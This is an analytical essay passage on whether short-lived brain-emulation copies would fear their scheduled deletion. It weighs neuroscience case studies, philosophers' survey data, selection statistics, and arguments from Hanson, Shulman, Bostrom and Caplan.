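Other evidence suggests that people treat their own deaths differently from everyone else's. *Prediction-based neural mechanisms for shielding the self from existential threat* (Dor-Ziderman et al., 2019) looked for this difference in the brain's automatic response to surprise. If someone sees the same picture several times and then a different one, their brain produces a distinctive signal about a quarter of a second later. The signal is hard to fake because the person doesn't have to do anything or even notice the change.

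Live Science's *Your Brain 'Shields' Itself from the Existential Threat of Death* describes a study of 24 people. Each saw a word that was either about death or merely unpleasant. Below it, either the participant's own face or a stranger's appeared several times in quick succession, followed by a blend of the two. The researchers measured the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. They found a surprise signal when a stranger's face appeared with a death word, and when either face appeared with an unpleasant word. They did not detect it when the participant's own face appeared with a death word. They propose that the brain has a built-in expectation that death happens to other people, and that it stops updating its predictions about the self when the self is linked with death.

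A missing signal in 24 people is modest evidence, and its relation to fear is unclear. In the 2019 study, people with a larger gap between the stranger and self conditions also took longer to answer questions about their fear of death. *Intact neurophysiological markers of death denial in long-term ayahuasca users* (Dor-Ziderman, David and Berkovich-Ohana, 2025) used the same task with 50 people who regularly took the psychedelic brew. Among them, the gap had no significant relation to how quickly they answered, how much fear they reported or how they scored on a standard death anxiety questionnaire. In *Brain Activation during Thoughts of One's Own Death*, older adults who thought about their own deaths showed extra activity in an area that helps hold back actions. The researchers think this area may also hold back the thought of death, though a brain scan alone can't establish that.

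If people do have such a bias, the lawyer's emulation would inherit it. Her own history would strengthen it, because every deletion she knows of happened to another copy, just as people learn about death by watching it happen to others. This might make it easy for her to agree at breakfast. The bias would protect a spur much less once she had found the contract on the desk and knew that she was the copy to be deleted. This is a guess from a brief experiment with words and faces, and nobody has tried the task with people who knew when they would die.

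### What deletion would set off

Most human deaths include something that the body treats as an emergency, but deletion needn't. A computer calculates the state of the model brain step by step, and an operator deletes the spur by not running the next step. The spur needn't feel the computation stop. If she is sitting comfortably at her desk when it does, no injury hurts her and no contact triggers a violent struggle like that of a rat in a predator's jaws.

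A spur's surroundings could still contain a threat. She has no attacker if she stops herself by pressing a button, but she does if she has asked for more time and sees a guard coming down the corridor. The guard would be virtual, but the red circle in the maze was a threat even though it was only a shape. Employers could avoid this by keeping her surroundings quiet and letting her press the button herself, at least while she was willing to.

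Whether an emulation can feel breathless depends on how the engineers model its body. Linssen and Lemmens argue that an emulation would need some kind of body, simulated or robotic, because the brain areas that handle movement and sensation are closely connected with those that handle planning and judgement. People readily adopt substitute bodies. When a person operates a robot through its camera and somebody holds the robot over a cliff, the operator's skin shows the same stress response as if her own body were in danger. So a spur would probably treat her virtual body as her own.

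An emulation's simulated body must send the brain the right signals. Any faithful emulation would include the brain's carbon dioxide sensors, and someone would have to set the acidity level they detect. The sensors would still work if the lungs were left out, and a badly chosen constant could make an emulation feel that she was suffocating all day. If the simulated lungs stopped even a minute before the brain did, an otherwise painless deletion could feel like suffocation. Stopping everything at the same time step would avoid this.

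A body model also affects how fear feels once it has started. When a person is frightened, her brain makes her heart race, and feeling it pound can frighten her more. In a spur with a crude body, the brain's command might have no effect, or the heart might keep beating at seventy beats per minute. The spur could then feel less of the bodily part of panic while still wanting very badly to leave. How much difference this would make is unclear, and Hanson's warning that crude models of emotion would mostly go mad also applies to simplifying the body in this way.

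Even without these triggers, the spur still knows that she will be deleted at six, and knowledge alone is enough to cause death anxiety, as the hiker in bed shows. Several of the worries on Neimeyer's list barely apply to her, because she leaves no corpse, the process needn't hurt, and she knows exactly when and how it will happen. Others apply fully. She will miss the dinner she was looking forward to this morning, and unless she chose the arrangement freely and still accepts it, she has lost control of the most important thing in her day. The worry about not existing also applies if she thinks the original is somebody else.

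How much a spur thinks she is losing also depends on whether she counts only her time as a copy or also the future she expected before she was copied. Becker argued that people who could live for 900 years would find an accidental death ten times as absurd, and so ten times as threatening, as people who live for 90. Linssen and Lemmens use this to argue that making emulations very safe wouldn't cure their death anxiety. By the same reasoning, a spur who counts only the hours since breakfast would find deletion almost trivial. But at breakfast she was a lawyer with decades ahead of her, and if she counts those, she is losing as much as anyone who dies young.

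Linssen and Lemmens expect death anxiety to persist in emulations because anyone with access to their computers could erase them. They allow that copies might comfort an emulation, as children comfort some people. They also describe an experiment in which researchers promised to make a virtual figure in each participant's likeness and keep it for future generations. When the participants learned afterwards that nobody would keep the figures, they became so angry that the researchers ended the study. Some of the anger was surely about the deception, but the participants also minded the deletion of something that merely looked like them, even though they were in no danger themselves.

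It is less certain that knowledge alone would cause panic. It can cause anxiety hours ahead, and the maze experiments suggest that defensive responses grow stronger as a known harm gets closer and harder to escape. But the people in those experiments had already felt the harm. A spur has no memory of being deleted, so her fear would have to come from what she has heard and imagined, like the fear of plane crashes, which makes some passengers panic but not most.

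### Evolved traits or framing?

In an online discussion of economies run by emulations, one commenter argued that an emulation will keep all the evolved traits of a human brain unless somebody alters it, deliberately or by accident. The commenter applied this to altruism. Evolution selects strongly against people who give themselves away for nothing, so the commenter expected an emulation to resist working only for an employer's benefit. Another participant replied that the employer might be the emulation's own copy family, and people do make sacrifices for relatives. The commenter was right about inheritance, and the same argument applies to death aversion, so an unaltered emulation would keep the human fear of death.

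Hanson doesn't dispute that. When a critic objected in a separate exchange that the future he described was full of death, Hanson replied that almost any competitive world is, if "death" is defined broadly enough. But he said that whether individuals often feel terror at an approaching end "depends far more on framing and psychology". By framing he means how people understand what is about to happen to them.

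The two claims are compatible because a brain mostly inherits tendencies to react to certain things. Someone who gets seasick still has that trait on dry land, but feels fine there. Similarly, a spur could have the lawyer's full capacity for terror and still spend a calm afternoon if nothing about deletion triggered it. The disagreement is about how much her fear depends on understanding what deletion means. If Hanson is right, the same spur might be calm when everyone calls six o'clock the end of the shift and terrified when they call it an execution. If humans have a general fear of ceasing to exist, the name should make little difference once she understands that she will have no more experiences.

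The evidence partly supports Hanson. Inhaling carbon dioxide frightens people even when they know they are safe, but an emulation can be deleted without that sensation. The remaining fear depends largely on what people believe about a threat. People in the maze study, for example, feared a red circle only because of what they knew about it. However, this shows that framing can create fear, and removing fear is harder. Religions have been framing death for thousands of years, and Navarrete and Fessler point out that they often make it more frightening. Calvinist preachers told their congregations that most people were going to eternal torment and that nobody could be sure of escaping it. A copy family could likewise come to believe that deleted spurs die horribly. Hanson argues that competition would favor the comforting belief instead.

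## Why could the fear not simply be edited out?

An employer who doubted that a comforting belief would last until a spur's deletion could try to change the spur's brain instead. An emulation is a computer file, so engineers could edit it. But they would have to know which part to change, and they could port a brain without learning where its fear of deletion is.

### Running without understanding

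An engineer can look up the state, connections and rules of any model neuron in the lawyer's file, but she has no list of the neurons that make the lawyer afraid. The rules describe how one cell responds to another, and they are the same whether the cell is involved in remembering a dinner or dreading a deadline. A fear is presumably a pattern across a great many cells, most of which have other functions too. If the engineer weakens the cells that are active when the spur thinks about six o'clock, she may also weaken its ability to think about what a client will need next year.

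Programmers face a milder version of this problem when they remove a function from old software, because they first have to find everything that depends on it. The problem may be especially bad in brains because of how they evolved. In Extropy, Hanson describes evolution as mostly leaving old, complex systems alone and wrapping new ones around them. The defensive responses that humans share with mice are old, so later parts of the brain have had a very long time to come to depend on them.

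Hanson allows for some changes to emulated minds. He assumes a thousand useful tweaks are available when he estimates wages, and he thinks engineers might enlarge or shrink particular brain regions. He thinks emulations are unlikely to lose a major human capacity completely, and more likely to lose some of an inclination, such as the inclination towards art, sex or parenting. A weaker fear of deletion would seem to fit this pattern. But he also expects some features of the mind to outlast the rest, including those that humans share with most mammals, and panic is surely one of those. Dread at the thought of not existing probably isn't, so by his reasoning tweaks might reduce the dread sooner than the panic. However, the dread depends on being able to picture the future, and an emulation working as a contract lawyer would need that ability throughout its work.

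### Searching by trial and error

Engineers could look for tweaks without understanding the brain. They save the lawyer's state at breakfast, make one change, such as making one type of cell a tenth less sensitive, and run a copy through a test day. Then they return to the saved state and repeat the day with a different change. Every copy starts out identical, so differences in sleep or temperament can't skew the comparison, as they can in experiments on human volunteers. Changes that help go into the next template, and the search continues from there.

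Hanson's 1994 article mentions combining crude modifications, "like the equivalent of neuroactive drugs or even torture", with reruns from identical starting points. He didn't advocate such experiments, but he thought that if they worked, someone would probably do them. Shulman considers software changes that mimic drugs, neurosurgery or altered genes. He expects most of them to leave the emulation cognitively impaired or mentally ill and a few to make it more productive. He has no experiment to support this estimate and gives no numbers, but it is hard to doubt, since random changes to a complicated working machine seldom improve it. Some useful changes would work only for copies of the person tested, while others would work for unrelated emulations too. Shulman also warns that competition could force emulations to adopt changes that raise output at some risk of insanity.

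Searching for a tweak that removes the fear of deletion is awkward, because a copy who expects to carry on after the test can't show how she would face deletion. Each test copy has to believe that she will be deleted at six o'clock, and the engineers have to watch her as the time approaches. They would have to frighten many copies to find a tweak that works. Tweaks can also interact, so two that are harmless separately might do serious damage together, and a thousand tweaks make about half a million pairs.

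### The woman who held the snake

Nobody can run such a search yet, but some diseases and inherited conditions have acted as crude edits to human brains. The best-known case is a woman researchers call S.M. Urbach-Wiethe disease, a rare genetic condition, destroyed the amygdala on each side of her brain when she was young.

*The Human Amygdala and the Induction and Experience of Fear* (Feinstein, Adolphs and colleagues, 2011) describes attempts to scare S.M., a 44-year-old woman. She had told the researchers for years that she hated snakes and tried to avoid them. But in a pet shop she held one for more than three minutes, stroked its scales, touched its tongue, and asked 15 times whether she could touch a bigger one that might bite. Her fear never rose above 2 on a scale of 0 to 10. In a haunted house she led the way for a group of strangers, laughed at the actors who jumped out at her,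 and poked one of them in the head because she was curious how it would feel. Over three months, a handheld device prompted her 156 times to rate her emotions, and she consistently gave "afraid" the lowest rating. She did report other emotions, and her intelligence, memory and language are normal.

This looks like quite a clean edit, and some of the results bear directly on spurs. The researchers gave S.M. eight questionnaires on fear, including the fear of dying, and she scored near the bottom. People have also threatened her with a knife and with a gun, and she nearly died in an act of domestic violence. She told the researchers that these events left her upset and angry but not afraid.

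Her anger should worry an employer. People want to go on living for many reasons besides fear of death, so a spur without fear could still understand that she was about to end, object to it, and calmly look for a way to survive.

### A breath of carbon dioxide

Feinstein and colleagues suspected that danger signals from inside the body might still frighten S.M., because these could act on the brainstem without passing through the amygdala. But the psychiatrist John Wemmie had found that in mice the amygdala itself detects carbon dioxide, and he expected the same in humans. To find out, Feinstein, Wemmie and their colleagues asked S.M. and two other women with the same disease, who were identical twins, to take a breath of gas containing 35 percent carbon dioxide, enough to set off the suffocation alarm.

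The Psychologist's *Extreme fear experienced without the amygdala* (2013) reports that S.M. was groping at the mask and crying for help within seconds. After the researchers took it off, her whole body went rigid, and she took about half a minute to begin calming down and let go of the experimenter's hand. The twins panicked too. All three panicked again when the researchers repeated the test, but ordinary air had no effect. Scientific American's *Humans Can Feel Terror Even If They Lack Brain's "Fear Center"* adds that all three had been afraid of suffocating and dying.

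Only three of 12 healthy volunteers panicked when they inhaled the same gas. If the brain damage made no difference, a split this lopsided would occur by chance about 4 percent of the time, and two of the three patients were identical twins, so the comparison is weaker than it looks. University of Iowa's *New study contends different areas of brain responsible for external versus internal threats* (2013) reports that the researchers suggested an intact amygdala may normally hold panic back. If they are right, the disease removed one kind of fear and made another worse. Wemmie, who had studied this response in mice, said the result completely surprised his team. An engineer editing a brain she didn't understand should expect similar surprises.

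Before inhaling the gas, many of the volunteers also began to sweat and their hearts sped up, but the patients showed no sign of nerves. Losing their amygdalae had apparently removed their fear in anticipation of the gas, but not their panic once they inhaled it. This would suit a spur, because she has all day to anticipate her deletion, and a well-designed deletion doesn't involve suffocation. So S.M. is a more encouraging example for employers than her panic suggests. But LeDoux took the experiment as further evidence that the brain has different systems for different threats, and S.M.'s reaction to the gas couldn't have been predicted from her behaviour around snakes. Engineers could make a spur calm about everything they thought to test and still miss something that would frighten her in her last minute.

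S.M.'s amygdala damage also left her very bad at noticing that a situation is turning dangerous and at learning to avoid it next time. Feinstein and colleagues think this is partly why she has come close to death so often. In laboratory tests she hardly learns to fear a signal that comes before something unpleasant, and she has trouble recognizing fear in other people's faces.

### Jo Cameron

A Scottish woman has a genetic mutation that is a much finer edit than the loss of both amygdalae. *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient with high anandamide* (Habib, Okorokov and colleagues, 2019) reported that she scored 0 out of 21 on an anxiety questionnaire and said she never panicked, even in a recent road accident. The Independent names her as Jo Cameron. She also feels very little pain. After surgeons removed a bone at the base of her thumb, she needed nothing stronger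 than paracetamol once the local anaesthetic had worn off. One of her hips had badly degenerated without hurting. She often doesn't notice that she is burning herself until she smells the burning.

Cameron is missing about 8,000 letters of DNA from a gene called *FAAH-OUT*, and she carries a common variant of its neighbour, *FAAH*. Together, these changes reduce an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a substance the body makes that acts on the same receptors as cannabis. Her blood contained about 70 percent more anandamide than the blood of four people researchers compared her with. Her son is missing the same stretch of DNA but does not carry the variant, and is only partly insensitive to pain.

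The two changes have wide effects. Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues (2023), in *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity*, grew skin cells from Cameron and four other women. In Cameron's cells, 797 genes were more than twice as active as in the other women's, and 348 were less than half as active. Some of these differences would appear between any two people, and skin cells can't show what happens in a brain. Still, Cameron is calm but also has memory lapses, such as losing words mid-sentence and forgetting where she put her keys. Studies of mice have linked a lack of the same enzyme to poor short-term memory.

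Drug companies have tried for about 20 years to reproduce some of Cameron's advantages by blocking this enzyme. Mikaeili and colleagues wrote in 2023 that none of the drugs had reached the clinic and that one had killed a trial participant, apparently because it also acted on other targets. So even knowing exactly which molecule to change hasn't been enough to produce a usable treatment.

It would be hard to give Cameron's calm to the lawyer. An emulation that models cells and their connections might not include genes, and Cameron's brain developed with her variants from the start. The engineers would have to raise the anandamide level in a brain that had developed without the increase, and nobody knows how much of her calm that would produce. The case report also includes nothing about how Cameron feels about dying, and someone who worries little day to day can still dislike the idea of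 death.

### Does the damage matter in eight hours?

S.M. and Cameron have lived with the drawbacks for decades, but a spur exists only until six o'clock. She has no dangerous neighbourhood to walk home through and no hip to wear out, and she can't burn her hand unless somebody has programmed the stove to burn. If she fails to learn what to avoid, the failure ends with her, and the original keeps an unedited brain and all her caution. An edit that would ruin a human life might therefore do a spur almost no harm, which is probably the best argument for editing spurs in particular.

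But it doesn't cover what she needs during the working day. Reviewing a contract partly means worrying on someone else's behalf. The lawyer reads a dull liability clause, feels uneasy without knowing why, and reads it again. S.M. is poor at spotting danger in the street, but it is unclear whether she would also miss it on paper. A surgeon's spur who felt no unease would be riskier. Memory lapses like Cameron's would be a nuisance to anyone who writes summaries for a living, and S.M.'s urge to touch whatever people told her was dangerous would be a bad trait in a police spur who had just read somebody's private records.

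The edit is worthwhile to the employer only if it costs less than the fear does. If fear lowers the spur's output by a tenth and the edit lowers it by a fifth, the employer makes more money by leaving her afraid. The only reason to make the edit would then be to spare her the distress.

An edit could also weaken the spur's tie to the original, and the forgetting view depends on that tie as much as on her calm. A spur who wakes at her desk with an altered brain may notice that she doesn't feel like herself, which gives her a new reason to think of the woman who will eat dinner tonight as somebody else.

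### Would the obstacle last?

In *Critical take on The Age of Em*, a mailing-list exchange with Hanson, one critic argued that emulations would be far easier to alter than this suggests, because engineers would have access to the state of every cell. The critic also thought the brain was so modular that engineers could keep someone's important memories and attitudes and clear out the rest. Hanson answered that nothing showed brains to be more modular than most software, and that the idea "just sounds like wishful thinking". S.M.'s case gives each of them some support. She lost her amygdalae, one small structure on each side of the brain, and kept her intelligence and most of her emotions, as the critic would predict. But the loss did not remove all of her fear.

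The point about access seems stronger than the one about modules. Engineers could run the lawyer's spur until half past five, save her state, and continue from it twice. In one run a colleague tells her that she will be deleted at six, and in the other that she will be retired. Because the runs are identical up to that sentence, the engineers can see, cell by cell, where they begin to differ. No doctor can do this with a living patient, who can hear the news for the first time only once and whose brain scan blurs thousands of cells together. The comparison would get harder to read within seconds, as the two spurs began thinking different thoughts. But the engineers could repeat it with other wordings and other people, pick out the cells that responded every time, and weaken them slightly, with much less guessing even though they still wouldn't understand the brain.

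Hanson accepts that the obstacle would end eventually. In *Extropy* he wrote that the era he was describing would be over once people understood the brain's organization well enough to modify it substantially. He and his critic disagree about how long that would take, and Hanson's own figures make a long wait hard to believe. In *The Age of Em*, he expects emulations typically to run at about a thousand times human speed, and he roughly estimates that the whole era would last a year or two. Emulations would experience that as one or two thousand years. It would be odd if they had complete access to their own brains for that long and never learned to do more than tweak them. The first spurs would probably have all of the lawyer's fear, because nobody would yet know how to remove it, but that is a much weaker reason to expect the same of spurs made near the end of the era.

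### The copies that go wrong

Any attempt to edit out the fear would have to be tested on someone. Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, has a closely related worry about the first emulations. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he warns that flawed early scans might produce brain-damaged emulations whom "we have a duty to take care of". He considers an emulation's suffering as bad as a human's. The article adds that it may be wrong to switch such emulations off, and that it is unclear whether scientists could store them while trying to make a better version. Sandberg's *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014) surveys the field's moral problems, and Taylor & Francis's *Can software suffer?* (2014) reports his conclusion that modellers urgently need to guard against suffering in software.

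Sandberg was talking about accidents, but a search for tweaks would deliberately damage many emulations. Shulman considers such a search feasible only if the experimenters can delete the failures and reuse the hardware. A duty to look after the failures would make it much more expensive, and if looking after them properly is impossible, it is hard to see how anyone could justify the search.

Defenders of the search could point out that it would spare many more copies than it harmed, but a test copy could suffer much more than an ordinary spur, so their bad days shouldn't be counted as equal. Suppose the engineers have to try 100,000 changes, each on one copy, before they find one that removes the fear and does little harm. A lawyer who makes eight spurs a day would need 34 years to make that many, but a copy family with a thousand such lawyers would need less than two weeks, and from then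 on every spur would be spared the fear. Still, an ordinary spur who is uneasy about being deleted at six o'clock is much better off than a test copy whose altered brain has made her psychotic or left her in a panic that nobody knows how to stop. Deleting the test copy afterwards doesn't help her while she is suffering, just as Parfit's patient gets little comfort before a painful operation from knowing that he will forget it.

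The engineers could begin with runs of a few minutes and stop at the first sign of distress. They could also save the copies that went wrong, instead of deleting them, until somebody learned how to repair them. A saved emulation that isn't running feels nothing, and storage is cheap, so this seems the least bad option, though it may still not be acceptable. But stopping early wouldn't work for the last stage of the search, because the engineers need to know how a copy behaves in her final minutes.

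Hanson hoped that nobody would need to experiment like this. In 1994 he suspected that ordinary human values were already varied and flexible enough, and he expected investors to look for the few capable people with the most extreme values.

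## Could people who do not mind be found and copied?

Choosing a person is much easier than editing a brain, because the engineers only have to copy what they find. Some people seem less troubled than others by the thought of dying, and an operator who has scanned one of them can make as many copies as she can pay to run.

### A few dozen people

An employer who wants a thousand calm workers has to find a thousand calm people if she hires humans, but only one if she uses copies of an emulation. Hanson predicted in Extropy that billions of copies of the first few dozen emulations might fill almost every kind of job. Those few dozen people wouldn't need to know every trade beforehand, because investors could lend one copy the money to learn a trade and then sell the labour of her copies, much as a software company recovers its development costs. Hanson thinks large families of copies would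 do best in standardized work such as contract law, where thousands of identical workers can share one reputation, and worst in trades that need many ways of thinking.

The right temperament could therefore be extremely rare. If one person in a million could face deletion as calmly as forgetting a party, about eight thousand such people would be alive today. An employer would have to recognize them and then persuade some to accept a scan that may destroy their brains.

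Who is scanned first also matters. Hanson expects the earliest emulations to have a lasting advantage, because they will have more experience and employers will know what they can do. But investors would have to choose those people before anyone had seen how a spur, or short-lived copy, reacts as its deletion approaches. If they chose people who minded deletion, calmer people scanned later would have to displace workers with perhaps centuries of experience.

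Hanson suggests that many of the first emulations might be made from cryonics patients, who arranged to have their bodies frozen in the hope of being revived, if legal permission to take their brains apart is easier to get. These people went to unusual trouble to avoid dying for good, so they don't sound like promising candidates for copies that wouldn't mind deletion. However, anybody who expects to survive freezing and reconstruction probably has a broad idea of what counts as survival. That might help a spur, or short-lived copy, think of the original's continuing life as her own.

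Willingness to be copied is also a poor guide to temperament. In the comments on *Superintelligence 18*, a guide for an online group that read the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, one reader argues that some people would consent to copying with almost no promises about what happens to the copy. The reader's obvious candidates are egoists who don't identify with their copies. Such people surely exist, but an egoist's copy is also an egoist. Bostrom makes this point about a selfish man called Bob, whose copy cares about itself just as Bob cares about himself. So an employer who recruits the people who agree most readily may end up with the spurs who will fight hardest to stay alive.

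### How much people differ

Donald Templer's 1970 questionnaire, one of the standard measures of death anxiety, has fifteen true-or-false statements. The Collett-Lester scale separates fear of being dead from fear of the process of dying, and fear of one's own death from fear of other people's. The first distinction would be useful here, since a spur might have strong reason to fear being dead even if it had no reason to fear the process.

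People who score high on neuroticism, a general tendency towards worry and distress, tend to report more death anxiety. Older adults tend to report less of it than young ones. Religious belief has a weaker and less consistent connection with death anxiety, perhaps because it can bring both hope of heaven and fear of hell.

If an employer scanned old people who are calm about death, the copies might not stay calm. They would remember a long life, but some old people are calm because they feel they have had their turn, or because they are tired and in pain. If a copy of such a person woke up with a healthy virtual body and the prospect of centuries of work, it might lose those reasons for being calm.

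Twin studies attribute a substantial part of the differences in neuroticism to genes. The size of that part would matter to a breeder, because a child inherits only her parents' genes. It doesn't matter to an operator who copies an adult, because the copy gets everything, including the person's temperament, the effects of upbringing, conclusions about death and any other stable trait.

The questionnaires are poorly suited to an employer looking for somebody exceptionally calm. A person who gives the calm answer to all fifteen of Templer's statements scores zero, and so does everyone who is calmer still. Jo Cameron's 0 out of 21 for anxiety has the same limitation, since she could be one in a hundred or one in a million and get the same score. These scales were designed to measure distress, so they are much better at separating frightened people from ordinary ones than at distinguishing among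 calm people.

### What philosophers believe about the teletransporter

Beliefs about survival are easier to count. The philosophers Bourget and Chalmers run the PhilPapers survey, which asks professional philosophers about well-known questions, including whether a person would survive the teletransporter, a version of Parfit's machine that destroys the original body at once. The 2009 survey, which Shulman cites, covered 931 philosophers from 99 departments. According to *What philosophers believe today*, 36.2 percent accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and 31.1 percent that she dies. The remaining 32.7 percent gave another answer.

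Bourget and Chalmers repeated the survey in 2020 with a broader group, of whom 1,785 finished it. Of the respondents, 35.2 percent chose survival and 40.1 percent chose death. The share choosing death rose partly because the 2009 survey counted people who skipped the question or didn't know the case as "other", while the 2020 percentages leave them out. Among respondents who took a side, the share choosing survival fell from about 54 percent to 47 percent, though the two surveys covered different populations.

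So roughly a third of philosophers hold something like the belief the forgetting view needs. If belief were enough, employers would hardly have to search. But Shulman points out that the question covers only a person's future descendants, such as the replica who steps out of the machine. The original isn't the spur's descendant. They are more like siblings, both descended from the woman at breakfast, and someone can expect to survive as her replica without expecting to survive as a sibling.

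Philosophers can also accept a principle but hesitate to apply it. In the 2020 survey, 705 respondents favoured a psychological account of personal identity, on which memory and character make someone the same person over time. Only 555 said that a person survives the teletransporter, which produces a replica with all her memories and her whole character. Some of the difference may come from people who skipped a question, but some respondents presumably accepted the theory and hesitated to apply it to the teletransporter, even on an online form with nothing at stake. The survey didn't measure how many of the 555 would step into the machine without fear.

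### Screening a thousand candidates

Suppose an employer gives 1,000 volunteers a test meant to predict how calm their spurs would be just before deletion. If the scores follow a bell curve, the top scorer will be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average. A standard deviation measures how widely scores vary, and about one person in six scores more than one standard deviation above the average.

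The winner's actual calm will almost certainly be less exceptional than her score, because part of a very high score is luck. How much less depends on the correlation between the test and the thing it is supposed to predict, which runs from 0 for a useless test to 1 for a perfect one. The expected calm of the chosen person is her score multiplied by that correlation:

expected gain in calm = correlation × score

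With a correlation of 0.3, the employer can expect to gain 0.3 × 3.2, or about 1 standard deviation. She can expect the person she picks from 1,000 candidates to be calmer than about five people in six, but there is about a 15 percent chance that this person is less calm than average. She might have done as well by picking the calmest of a handful of people whose calmness she knew. With a correlation of 0.9, the expected gain is 2.9 standard deviations, and the person she picks is almost certain to be much calmer than average.

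Nobody knows how strongly any existing test correlates with a spur's behaviour when facing deletion, since no spur has ever faced it. A correlation near 0.3 would be respectable for a questionnaire predicting behaviour in an extreme situation the person has never experienced. To get near 0.9, the employer would probably have to copy the candidates and run the copies until they are deleted.

Improving the test would help more than enlarging the pool. The best of a million candidates would score about 4.9 standard deviations above average, but at a correlation of 0.3 the gain would be only about 1.5. Raising the correlation to 0.5 with the original thousand candidates would yield slightly more, at 1.6.

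Whether a gain of 1 standard deviation is enough depends on how calm a spur needs to be. If the average person is nearly calm enough already, even the weak test would be useful. But suppose that only one person in 10,000 could truly feel deletion as forgetting. The top scorer of the thousand on the weak test would then have about a one in 500 chance of being such a person. That is twenty times better than choosing at random, but the employer would still very probably make a billion copies of someone who could not feel deletion that way.

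These figures assume that calm follows a bell curve even at the extremes, and it may not. A few people might be different in kind, as S.M. was because of her brain damage, and an employer who found one could do much better than the calculation suggests. If no such people exist, the bell curve could instead make the search look too easy, because it assumes that someone four or five standard deviations from the average can be found.

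### The lawyer also has to be good at law

Employers would copy a lawyer a billion times only if the lawyer was good at the job as well as calm about being deleted. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, a reply to a critic, Hanson writes that the best comparison for emulations is the few hundred most productive people in the world today. Each requirement like this leaves fewer people among whom to find a calm one.

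If only the best 1 percent of the thousand volunteers are good enough at the job, there are ten candidates. The best of ten scores about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the weak test yields a gain of half a standard deviation. An employer who insists on Hanson's few hundred can't take only the top scorer, because she needs several dozen templates for different kinds of work. If she takes 30 people out of 300, they average about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean.

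| Candidates and choice | Gain at a correlation of 0.3 | Gain at a correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 1,000,000 | 1.5 | 4.4 |
| Best of 1,000 | 1.0 | 2.9 |
| Best 30 of 300 top workers | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Best of 10 good workers | 0.5 | 1.4 |

*Expected gain in calm, in standard deviations above the average person, if calm and working ability are unrelated.*

Calm and skill at work may be related. Very anxious people often find it hard to concentrate, so good workers might be a little calmer than average, which would help the employer. But a contract lawyer earns her fee partly by worrying about clauses that other people skim. Bostrom considers the possibility that the most productive attitude in most jobs could be a sullen or anxious determination to get through the work without mistakes, though he claims only that nobody knows this to be false. If it is true, the employer's best workers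 would tend to be among the least calm.

She could look for people who worry about clauses but not about dying. Some probably exist, since general anxiety and death anxiety are related but distinct. She would need a test that distinguishes the two, because screening with a general measure of neuroticism would exclude many of the people she wanted.

### Docile is not the same as calm

The economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, thinks employers would look for a simpler trait, docility. Caplan (2016) argues that humans would at first decide which brains to copy, and that most humans wouldn't regard emulations as human. Unless law or morality stopped them, self-interest would lead them to choose docile personalities and treat the copies as slaves. In a review of Hanson's book, Caplan asks why emulations wouldn't mostly be copies of the most robot-like people, "humble workaholics with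 minimal personal life". His economic reason, given in *Robin's Turing Test*, is that an owner doesn't have to spend anything on frightening a docile slave into obedience.

Someone with very little personal life would have less to lose at six o'clock, since she has no dinner with a friend to miss and may care more about the contracts than about the evening. But a docile spur may press the button because she can't bring herself to refuse, and some people are docile because they are easily frightened. An employer who selected only for obedience could fill an office with spurs who never made trouble but dreaded their deletion every afternoon. Caplan wouldn't share this concern, because he doubts that emulations would be conscious at all and writes that they would feel no more pain than paper in a shredder.

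Caplan's scheme also relies on fear. He would make a few dozen copies of an emulation, give them "life-or-death incentives to excel" to find out what it can do, and then hold all later copies to the best result. This works only on copies who care whether they live. A spur who thinks of deletion as forgetting an afternoon would not fear the threat, so an owner who relied on it would have to avoid copying the people the forgetting view depends on. The owner could threaten pain instead, as Caplan suggests, but then calm about deletion would be less useful to the owner than Hanson supposes.

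Hanson accepts that emulations might be somewhat more submissive than workers today. Workers in rich countries already put up with more open ranking than most foragers or farmers would have tolerated, and between about 1820 and 1850 men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week. But he finds extreme submission implausible. He thinks threats of pain are useful mainly for routine and physical labour, and he doubts that torture would make the few hundred most productive people more productive in the long run.

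Caplan and Hanson may both be right about different jobs. An emulation who manages a company for years has to take the initiative, and obedience isn't much use to her. A spur who reviews one contract and ends by evening needs far less initiative. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson reports Caplan as saying that the entire analysis depends on which people get emulated, and that there is no standard academic theory of that. This seems fair, and it applies as much to Caplan's prediction as to Hanson's.

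Bostrom's chapter on an economy of digital minds comes closest to describing the motivation an employer would want. He imagines a short-lived worker who wakes rested and keen. The worker remembers years of training and graduating at the top of his class, then a holiday, a good night's sleep, a rousing speech and some stirring music. Dying at the end of the day doesn't much trouble him. Bostrom reasons that emulations with neuroses about death would be less productive, so nobody would have selected them. He adds in a note that some emulations might identify with all the copies made from their template, and would then regard their own deletion as a kind of forgetting.

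Much of this worker's good mood comes from the morning before the copying, so an employer could arrange it for nearly anyone. That mood may fade during the day, and any that remains at six has to come from selecting the right person. Bostrom and Hanson both assume that a fear of death lowers output, but neither has evidence for it. A little dread might even motivate a spur who takes pride in her work, as a deadline would, and selecting for output would then not remove it.

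### Would competition do the choosing?

Employers who choose badly might still end up with calm workers if families of calm copies drove the others out of business. Hanson argues in Extropy that as investors pay for more copies, wages fall, and people who want a comfortable life stop copying themselves while those who would accept very little keep doing so. He thinks the population would soon consist mostly of copies of the few people with the most extreme values, including a relaxed view of a copy's ending, which he compares to forgetting a party.

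Hanson's process selects for two attitudes that are in tension. The winners must "value life even when life is hard", or they wouldn't think a copy on the lowest wages was worth making. They must also not much mind when a copy ends. Someone who loves life enough to accept it on any terms might be reluctant to give it up so soon. The two attitudes are compatible if she cares that someone like her is alive but doesn't mind which copy it is. The process would have to select people with both attitudes, who are rarer than people with either one.

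Shulman predicts that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of emulations ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Such a group could copy and delete its members freely, while emulations who cared about their own survival would resist. In a perfectly competitive market, wages would fall until they just covered the rent on an emulation's computer. Even a modest advantage would then let one group outbid another for hardware, and the losers couldn't afford the computers they need to exist.

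Competition of this kind makes fear more costly to an employer. A frightened spur may still be cheaper than an ordinary emulation, but she is worse value than a rival's calm spur if fear reduces her work even slightly. If the lawyer's spurs do a tenth less work because they are afraid, a firm with calm spurs can charge a little less and take her clients.

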